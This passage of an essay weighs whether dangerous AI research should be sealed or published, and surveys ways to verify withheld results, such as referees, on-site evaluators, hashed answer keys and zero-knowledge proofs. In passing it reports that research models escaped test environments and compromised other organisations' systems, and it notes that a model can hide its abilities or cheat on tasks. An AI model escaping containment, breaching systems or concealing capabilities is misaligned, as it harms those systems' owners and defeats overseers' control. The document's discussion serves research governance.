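Publishing a result does not help an attacker who would have discovered it anyway or got it from another attacker. Authors often make a similar argument that another researcher will soon publish the same result, so withholding it is pointless. The French team reasoned similarly in 1939. Shevlane and Dafoe think that reviewers should ignore this argument, because every author in a field can make it. They think an author should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This seems right for a journal that sees most of a field's papers, since its decision affects nearly everyone in the field. It is less convincing for a lone author, who may give up the credit without delaying anyone.

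To use a result, an attacker also has to notice the paper, understand it and have the other resources needed. Some papers contain nearly everything a person needs to do harm, while others are useless without a lot of money and know-how. Fermi's carbon measurement was closer to the second kind for Germany, which lacked pure graphite. Defensive findings can help attackers too, since they can learn what to evade from a description of a detector.

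It follows that publication matters most to people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a paper:

- A new insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly got there on their own.
- Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves from the paper.
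- Trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

Defenders, too, may already have the result, or may be unable to use it. They probably know about a technology's one obvious misuse and gain little from a warning, but if the technology has many hidden weaknesses, news of one is valuable. The reviewer must also estimate how many people will start work on a remedy after reading the paper, and whether a remedy is possible. It may not be if the weakness is built into the system, or if the attack is impossible to detect or too powerful for any defence. Finally, somebody has to put the remedy in place. A company can change its own website's code centrally, but replacing every lock in a city takes the cooperation of all their owners.

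The greater the possible harm, the more it matters whether publishing would increase or reduce it. Shevlane and Dafoe also want reviewers to compare several ways of releasing a paper, such as with code, without code, or with a tool for detecting misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main analysis covers deliberate misuse, but people who want to slow AI down worry at least as much about careless developers. In an appendix, they suggest that the framework also works for accidents if negligent users take the place of attackers. This is partly true, but the substitution changes who is in the Goldilocks zone. The negligent users who matter most for advanced AI are well-funded laboratories, which can write their own code and pay for their own training, so the insight is the part worth withholding. The same laboratories would also have to install any safety measure, which makes them both the attackers and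 the defenders in the framework, so a reviewer can't help one group without helping the other.

### Why AI may differ from software flaws

People who argue about publishing AI research have borrowed heavily from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn the maker first and publish later. This makes sense for software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

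Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves against a nuclear attack.

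Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks than the software, because AI systems imitate people and so exploit social habits. They cite criminals who phoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit.

Automatic detection, the usual answer to this problem, has limits. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect fake news. When they kept only the Grover articles that passed a detector, those articles were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting cloned voices might also mean monitoring ordinary telephone calls and wrongly flagging some of them.

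Defenders do not always need the paper. A company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers, so when its platform is the target, publication helps attackers more, because the company is more likely than most of them to discover the insight independently.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They don't estimate the fraction. Their evidence is a set of examples, mostly about fake text and speech, so it supports their warning against borrowing rules from computer security better than it supports any particular rule for AI.

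### Openness in the short and the long term

Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that security is only one consideration. Economic growth and scientific progress also depend on publication. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers these wider effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms.

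Bostrom thinks openness is good in the short term because it lets more people use existing techniques at almost no extra cost. The medium term is harder to judge because new research needs funding. If a law or norm forced every developer to be open, companies might invest less because they could no longer profit from their ideas. Bostrom can't say whether this would speed up or slow down progress overall. A single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress. He expects faster progress to be beneficial over both periods, mainly for economic reasons, despite dangers such as new weapons and surveillance.

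If secrecy lets companies profit more from their ideas, they may spend more on research, which could offset some of the delay from controlling publication.

For the long term, Bostrom's concern is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. He wants such systems to do what their designers intend, and whoever controls them to use them for the common good. He expects slightly more openness to affect the speed of progress only modestly. He worries more that it would let competitors catch up with one another.

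If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system is working, a developer a year ahead of its rivals can add it and still finish first. In a close race, the same developer would lose the lead to a less careful one, and the more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system less capable.

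If Bostrom is right, a sealed journal could do some good even if it barely slowed the field, provided that the leading developer used its lead to be careful. It would do less good if it passed every sealed paper to all the leading developers.

He also sees long-term benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, and it lets outsiders work on safety. His conclusion also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who gives priority to people now alive has more reason to want superhuman AI soon.

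Bostrom judges each kind of information separately. He thinks developers should share their safety techniques and be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Openness about what their systems can do has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code is most dangerous close to the arrival of advanced AI. It does less harm early on, when the information would have spread anyway before it mattered. A developer could therefore publish its science and code at first and stop later, although a promise to share means little if the developer can stop whenever it likes.

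A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, builds on Bostrom's analysis and argues for a compromise. Decisions about technical information, such as papers and code, would be separate from decisions about strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. Grace's journal would seal only technical information.

### The case for publishing

Many AI researchers think secrecy is the greater danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who expects a few proprietary AI systems to control what everyone reads and sees. He rates the harm from this "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" that misuse of open systems might cause, and considers the benefits of open systems for safety, progress and cultural diversity overwhelming. LeCun was talking about models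 that anyone can download, but his argument applies to papers too, since a company that keeps a method secret can be the only one to build systems with it. Elon Musk argued similarly when he helped to found OpenAI. Bostrom quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz claimed that secrecy about technology does more harm than good in the long run, even between hostile powers, and that more open societies end up with better technology and greater security. The forum post *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* discusses the essay.

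The best safety argument for openness is probably that it allows outside scrutiny. Bostrom himself argues that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because tests quickly show when it doesn't work. Outsiders could correct this bias. They may also be more willing than a company's staff to work on safety, which benefits everybody but earns the company little. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets the public see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

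In a message from OpenAI's early years, reproduced in Willison (2024), Ilya Sutskever argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would be fine not to share the science as advanced AI came closer. He also wrote that openness was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", which gives little sign that he valued it for the scrutiny it allows. Bostrom's reply to Musk is that having many AI systems doesn't guarantee that any of them serves human interests, since systems built on the same published code may all share the same flaw.

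Neither reply fully answers the argument from scrutiny. Bostrom would like outside researchers to help with safety without receiving too much sensitive information. Whether this can work depends on who picks them, because a company that chooses its own critics can choose lenient ones. Publication avoids this problem because anyone can criticise published work. But critics of a safety technique often don't need to know how to build the model, so a reviewer could publish the technique without those details.

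### Papers that serve both purposes

Deciding which results to withhold is difficult because many papers are both capabilities research and safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one example. A more recent one is the method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek described in its January 2025 paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before it answered, and became much better at these problems.

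By that description the R1 paper is plainly capabilities research. But a person or another model can also read written reasoning for signs that the system is cheating on its task, although what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Withholding the paper would have kept a powerful training method from careless developers, but it would also have made it harder for safety researchers outside the big companies to study how such reasoning arises and when to trust it.

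Definitions of safety research don't settle these cases. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers about safety research, which they described as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Any company would want to sell a system like that. A 2016 survey used a narrower definition, covering only research aimed primarily at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. That is closer to what a journal needs, but it relies on researchers' aims, which authors who want to publish can describe however they like.

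A paper's effects also depend on what others later do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole line of research and the models it is likely to produce. This is sensible, but it makes the reviewer's job even more speculative. Applied strictly, it could justify withholding almost any paper on how to train a neural network.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld part of its work on the language model GPT-2. It published a paper and a small version of the model but kept back the weights of the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce convincing fake product reviews, comments and news. It called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI released the full model about eight months after the first announcement.

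Other researchers objected quickly. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, built and published a version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that in computer security a delay often lasts only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous. When his team released one in full, he said they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to guard against them. The Grover team published its code and data immediately, but for some months gave the weights of the larger models only to researchers who asked by email.

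The Brown replication shows that withholding weights only briefly delays skilled people who already have the method. It doesn't show that withholding is futile, because most would-be propagandists had neither the skills nor the access to computers that let the students work from OpenAI's paper. Once the students had published their copy, such people no longer needed either.

Critics also said GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. This was a fair description of GPT-2, but Grover and a Salesforce model soon let users specify things like an article's title. A reviewer who cleared GPT-2 because it was hard to steer would have been wrong about the line of research within the year.

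The episode changed the debate more than it changed OpenAI's own practice. Conferences began asking authors about the consequences of their work, while OpenAI went on to withhold more. Its GPT-4 report also left out the method, so outsiders could no longer work from a published method as the students had.

### Who should do the screening

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, makes six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asks authors to state in each paper what is new, what might follow from it and how much computing power it took, and to discuss consequences with colleagues. Research leaders should review projects early and praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should send risky papers to a separate panel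 of experts from several disciplines. The panel could ask authors to cut passages, release work in stages or give code only to people it has vetted.

Authors know their work best and can act before anyone else has seen it. But they also want to publish, and they may not see what their results mean to others, as happened with McMillan and Abelson in 1940. Partnership on AI warns journals against judging a paper's danger only by the risks its author lists, because this would penalize authors for being honest. If a journal also rewarded authors for withholding results, they might exaggerate the danger instead.

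An employer can stop a paper before it is published, and may know about unpublished projects that make the paper more dangerous. But it may also use its review to protect its products, as DeepMind reportedly has. Universities mostly had no such review when the Partnership wrote, apart from the boards that protect human subjects.

Conferences and journals have less reason to protect any one company. But their referees are already overworked and usually know more about algorithms than about weapons or propaganda. By the time they see a paper, it may already be online as a preprint.

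An outside committee could bring in the missing expertise and compare papers from competing laboratories. The Partnership suggests looking at the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that could be turned into a weapon. That board covers only one country, and it once recommended removing parts of some bird flu research, then reversed itself. A committee for AI could also attract thieves, because it would hold the field's most dangerous papers in one place.

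Authors and employers should probably screen papers first, with a committee to settle doubtful cases and check a sample of what the employers block. The committee would need written criteria. The Partnership proposes risk levels like those for biology laboratories, and lists features that might put a paper in a higher level. Two of these, making some activity vastly easier to scale up and departing radically from common model designs, would apply to a good deal of capabilities research. Most of the others concern vulnerable groups, human rights or the impersonation of people.

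### Conference rules from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to state their work's broader impact. Ethics advisers also reviewed some of that year's papers, and NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds, as Zhang and colleagues report. In 2021, the conference introduced a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact.

The checklist is still in use. In its formatting instructions, NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of content, not counting the checklist. Under the checklist guidelines, NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before any referee reads them. Submissions can also go to ethics review. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label these papers publicly, and shows the reviews anonymously to authors and the main referees. Authors whose papers are accepted may publish their ethics reviews. The secrecy is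 useful because readers could use a public flag to decide which papers to look at first.

In computational linguistics, ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* asks authors to discuss their work's limitations and its possible effects on society, good or bad. It draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

These rules make authors think about consequences, but they don't do what Grace wants. An ethics reviewer would find little to object to in a paper that makes training cheaper and has no obvious victim. The emphasis on reproducibility also encourages authors to disclose more, so a reviewer who wanted to keep a method secret would be going against what the rest of the form encourages.

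### What researchers would accept

The best evidence on researchers' attitudes is seven years old. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

One question concerned pre-publication review. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of doing harm. The lead and senior authors would take part, the discussion would last at least an hour, and it could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. Respondents said whether machine-learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise this, taking the cost into account. Of the 373 people who answered:

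| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 14% |
| Don't know | 6% |

Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and were cited less often, so the results may not represent senior staff at big companies.

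The 59% who agreed were endorsing an hour's conversation in which authors take part. Letting a journal seal their papers would be a much bigger step, and other answers suggest that respondents would resist it. Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, and support for sharing results and detailed methods was nearly as strong. Only 22% said the same of trained models. Researchers were therefore most willing to withhold trained models and least willing to withhold ideas and measurements, which are the parts a journal could seal.

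### What a good screen would catch

Because dangerous papers are rare, they would be hard to find even if authors cooperated. Suppose a venue receives 20,000 submissions, 100 of them dangerous, and its reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag only 2% of the rest. These figures are invented, and real reviewers would probably do worse.

The screen finds 90 dangerous papers and misses 10. It also flags 2% of the 19,900 harmless papers, which is 398. Reviewers end up with 488 flagged papers, of which about 18% are dangerous. In general, if $p$ is the share of submissions that are dangerous, $s$ the share of those that the screen catches and $f$ the share of harmless papers that it flags, then

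$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.18$$

The result depends heavily on $f$. For half the flags to be right, reviewers could wrongly flag only about 0.45% of harmless papers. If only 10 of the 20,000 papers were dangerous, about 2% of flags would be right.

A venue that sealed every flagged paper would seal more than four harmless papers for each dangerous one. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason for a closer look. If a committee then reviewed the 488 flagged papers and judged nine out of ten of each kind correctly, it would seal 81 dangerous papers and about 40 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the sealed papers would be dangerous. However, 19 dangerous papers would get through instead of 10. If three committee members each spent an hour on every paper, the review would take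 about 1,460 hours, which is a lot of time but feasible.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the committee's mistakes are independent of the first reviewers'. Both groups would tend to recognise familiar dangers and overlook new ones. The papers they missed might therefore include some of the most important, and a venue that trusted its screening would have little reason to look for them.

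## Checking a result without revealing it

A journal that seals a paper has to tell readers that the result is sound without showing them why. If the journal is wrong too often, readers will stop believing its announcements, and authors will have little reason to send it their work.

Suppose an author claims that a new training method halves the cost of building a language model. The journal would want to check three separate things:

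- The result is true. The model really does reach the stated score at half the usual cost.
- The method caused it. The saving comes from the new method rather than from better data, careful tuning or luck.
- The authors have it. They hold a working method, and aren't bluffing to impress investors or to claim credit for something they expect to find later.

The techniques below start with those that ask readers to trust particular people and end with one that relies mostly on mathematics.

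| Technique | Is it true? | Did the method cause it? | Do the authors have it? | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential referee | Partly | Partly | Yes | The referee and the editor |
| Classified journal | Partly | Partly | Yes | The state and the referees it clears |
| Evaluator inside the company | Yes | Yes, given enough computing time | Yes | The evaluator, and the company's choice of what to show |
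| Test of behaviour | Yes, for the tasks set | No | They have a system that works, by whatever method | Whoever sets and marks the test |
| Hashed answer key | Only that experts agree | No | Yes, for short answers | The experts who wrote the key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the exact statement proved | Only if the statement covers it | Yes | The mathematics and the checking software |

### Referees who keep the secret

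The simplest method is ordinary peer review with a promise of secrecy. The *Physical Review* did roughly this in 1940, when it accepted Szilárd's reactor paper and then held it back. The referee reads the whole paper, so there is little doubt that the authors have a method.

It is harder to tell from a manuscript whether the method works. Most AI results are experimental, and researchers usually find out what caused a gain by running an ablation, in which they retrain the same model without the new part and compare the two versions. Authors normally run their own ablations, and a referee who only reads the manuscript has to trust the results. A referee with the code could repeat the ablations on a small model. But if the method only matters for very large models, a rerun may cost more than any journal could pay.

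Each referee also learns the secret, and the people best qualified to judge a new training method often work for the author's competitors.

States have tried the same thing with more people. In 2013 the US intelligence community set up the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* (JSCoRE), a peer-reviewed journal for classified work on computer security. *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the official justification that researchers doing secret work in this field had no widely recognised, high-quality venue. JSCoRE's predecessors included the *Journal of Defense Research*, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to run.

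A classified journal has readers as well as referees, so it keeps some of the error-checking that a sealed paper loses. But the readers all need security clearances, and outsiders learn almost nothing. When the National Security Agency released the contents pages of JSCoRE's first three volumes after a freedom-of-information request, it blacked out many titles, including one that a public Government Accountability Office report had already cited. Grace's journal would have to add the public announcement that JSCoRE leaves out.

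### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works inside a company can see much more than a referee who has only a manuscript. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest to verify because the evidence stays in the laboratories that produce it. He cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had escaped test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced it.

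In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both were addressing the pace of AI development rather than the refereeing of research. But an on-site evaluator with access to training records and some computing time could also run a check that referees usually can't. The evaluator could choose one of the company's claims, have staff retrain a model without the new method and see whether the gain disappears.

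Such an evaluator could in principle check all three things, but outside readers would get only a verdict. The company decides what the evaluator may see and probably what they may say, and it may also choose the evaluator. An evaluator who served several companies would be a better judge of what is new, but would also know each company's secrets while working for its rivals.

### Showing what a system can do

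A company can reveal less by letting outsiders test the system while keeping its method secret. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. Former medallists graded the answers, which OpenAI published. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), a researcher on the project credited "new experimental general-purpose techniques" but didn't say what they were.

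In a better-designed test in February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* explains that none of the problems had appeared online, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and claimed six solutions, then withdrew one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review.

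OpenAI went much further on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI says hundreds of them solve open problems or make significant progress on them. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI also released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups.

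This is unusually easy in mathematics. A proof contains the evidence for its result, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. A computer can check it too, if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that about 42% of the collection's main results had a Lean version at the time. The title gives 719 because OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after release, after a sign error was found. OpenAI also revised another fourteen.

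How the model produced the proofs is another matter. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians, which urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. OpenAI gave an average, the equivalent of about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service per result, but not the prompts or the figures for individual problems. It also said that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whom Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. (Engadget also writes that the advisory group confirmed the results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says it has not endorsed them, which seems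 more likely given how recently they came out.)

Sutherland has some reason to be cautious. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results from a model the company had not yet released, on problems where it said the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show where its ideas came from, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

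Testing a system's behaviour shows the journal that the system can do something, but not why. The results are fairly good evidence that the company has some method, but they can't show that it is the one in the sealed paper.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a different kind of evidence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he gives the scores that the company uses to track pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model assigns probability $p$ to each token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over $n$ tokens is

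$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the recent model that began to produce important mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to choosing among 2.1.

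Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits using this measure, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He published no training method, but he admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies normally treat such data as trade secrets.

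The figures are weaker evidence than the manuscripts because OpenAI measured them on its own private code, so readers can't check them at all. thezvi collects several doubts about them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which alters the score per token. OpenAI itself says the sample of text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

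Pachocki himself also points out that developers train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length. He attributes the fast progress of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

Another developer can at least run the same test on its own model. According to a Japanese report reposted in Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, Microsoft's AI division says its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set. If so, the two companies compared their models without exchanging methods. Somebody would still have to confirm both scores. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters story which noted that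 the proposal doesn't say who would verify that developers had met its safety conditions.

### Hashed answer keys

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, suggests a way to test in public whether somebody already knows a dangerous fact, without publishing the fact. The method uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text.

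The procedure has four steps:

1. Several experts each write questions with short answers. They hash every answer together with its question, and send an auditor the questions and the codes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, and hash these answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, or on which the codes disagree.
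4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their codes. Anyone who thinks they know an answer can hash it and see whether it matches.

Bricman designed the scheme to test whether language models know things that would help with bioterrorism or cyberwarfare, without the auditor ever learning the answers. A journal could also use it to find out whether a second laboratory already has a sealed result.

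Answers must be exact, since a difference of one letter prevents a match, and they must be hard to guess. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. This protects an obscure chemical name well, but it would not have protected Fermi's carbon measurement, because a German physicist who expected a value between 1 and 10 millibarns, to one decimal place, could have tried all the possibilities in an hour and a half. Many secrets in AI, such as the best ratio of data to model size, could be guessed in the same way. A language model can also shorten the search by proposing likely answers first.

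Even a perfect match shows only that somebody knows what the experts believe, and the experts may all be wrong. A system can also hide that it is able to answer correctly.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Anna publishes the number 8 and claims to know a secret number $x$ such that $5^x$ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 23. (Her secret is 6, because $5^6 = 15{,}625 = 23 \times 679 + 8$.) She wants to convince Ben that she knows $x$ without telling him what it is.

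1. Anna picks a random number $r$ from 0 to 21, say 3. She sends Ben the remainder of $5^3$, which is 10.
2. Ben tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Anna sends $r$. Ben checks that $5^3$ does leave 10.
4. If it lands tails, Anna sends $r + x$, which is 9, subtracting 22 if the sum is above 21. Ben checks that $5^9$ leaves the same remainder as $10 \times 8$. Both leave 11.
5. They start again with a new $r$.

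If Anna doesn't know $x$, she can prepare for heads by picking $r$ honestly, or for tails by picking her answer first and working backwards. She can't prepare for both, because if she could give both answers, she could subtract one from the other and get $x$. Without $x$, she therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round and about a one in a million chance of passing 20.

Ben learns nothing about $x$. He sees either a random number or $x$ plus a random number he doesn't know. He could have written an equally convincing record of the conversation himself, by first deciding how each coin would land, so the record can't contain anything he didn't already have.

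Ben could find $x$ here by trying every value, because 23 is so small. When the number is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find $x$ in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Finding $x$ is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern cryptography depends on its being hard.

Anna can also produce the proof without Ben. She hashes her own messages and uses the resulting code as the coin tosses. Because she can't control the code, one published proof with enough rounds will convince everybody. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir method.

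The same idea extends from one equation to a whole program, because software can translate each step of a computation into equations. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and prints 5. Anyone can check from the proof that the program ran correctly and printed 5, but they can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

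A zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines for AI models. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince an honest checker. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true.

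### Google's hidden circuits

The closest example so far of what Grace has in mind comes from quantum computing. At the end of March 2026, a team from Google, Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation announced a better way to break elliptic curve cryptography. They published a proof that they had the method but kept the method itself secret.

Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a version of Anna's problem that uses points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers. It protects Bitcoin, most other cryptocurrencies and a lot of internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problem with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built such a machine, so the main question is how large it would need to be.

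Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that they have two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that mostly determine the running time. The team estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

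Google's researchers had published full details of their improved methods for breaking RSA, another common form of encryption. This time they thought attackers could obtain a detailed plan. The short embargo usual for software flaws would not have helped, because cryptocurrencies have no central owner who can install a patch, and moving them to new cryptography will take years.

Saying nothing would also have been bad, since cryptocurrency owners who overestimate the difficulty of a quantum attack will put off protecting their coins. But an unsupported claim could cause a panic and damage a currency that depends on public confidence. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that Google talked to the US government before publishing, and urges other teams to follow its example.

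The proof covers one part of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for nearly all the cost. Babbush and colleagues wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as its private input and does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit and makes it public, which fixes the circuit the team is talking about.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test cases, so the team can't pick easy ones.
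3. It simulates the circuit on every test and checks the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the team used only kinds of operation that are easy to simulate.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops if they exceed the stated limits.

The published proof shows that this program ran to the end. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong answers, so the circuit only has to be right nearly always. If it were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of its passing every test would be at most

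$$(1 - 0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

which is negligible. To get from one addition to the whole attack, the team uses standard techniques from earlier papers. The attack needs 512 additions. Handling them 16 at a time leaves 32, and four of those can be replaced with cheaper steps, so 28 remain. Each also needs some table lookups, which cost $3 \times 2^{16}$ gates. For the circuit with fewer qubits, that makes

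$$(2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \times 28 \approx 81 \text{ million gates}$$

| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
| Claimed, for the whole attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, lists what remains unproven. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the attack, or how small errors add up over 28 additions. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes that error rates seen on small machines will hold on very large ones. The consultancy still thinks the result is strong enough to act on, and recommends that its clients design new systems to withstand quantum computers.

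Its larger complaint is that readers can verify the claim but can't audit it. If the circuit were published, other researchers could improve it or find mistakes in the reasoning around it. With only a proof, they can confirm just the statement the authors chose to prove. Any sealed journal would have this problem, and it gets worse if less careful teams adopt the practice.

The proof's wording also reveals two general features of the team's approach, though both are common in earlier work. The team wanted readers to know the size of the result because the announcement was supposed to alarm people. A journal trying to slow a field down would have a harder problem, because competitors could learn what to aim for from the same exact statement that makes a proof convincing.

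### The forged proof

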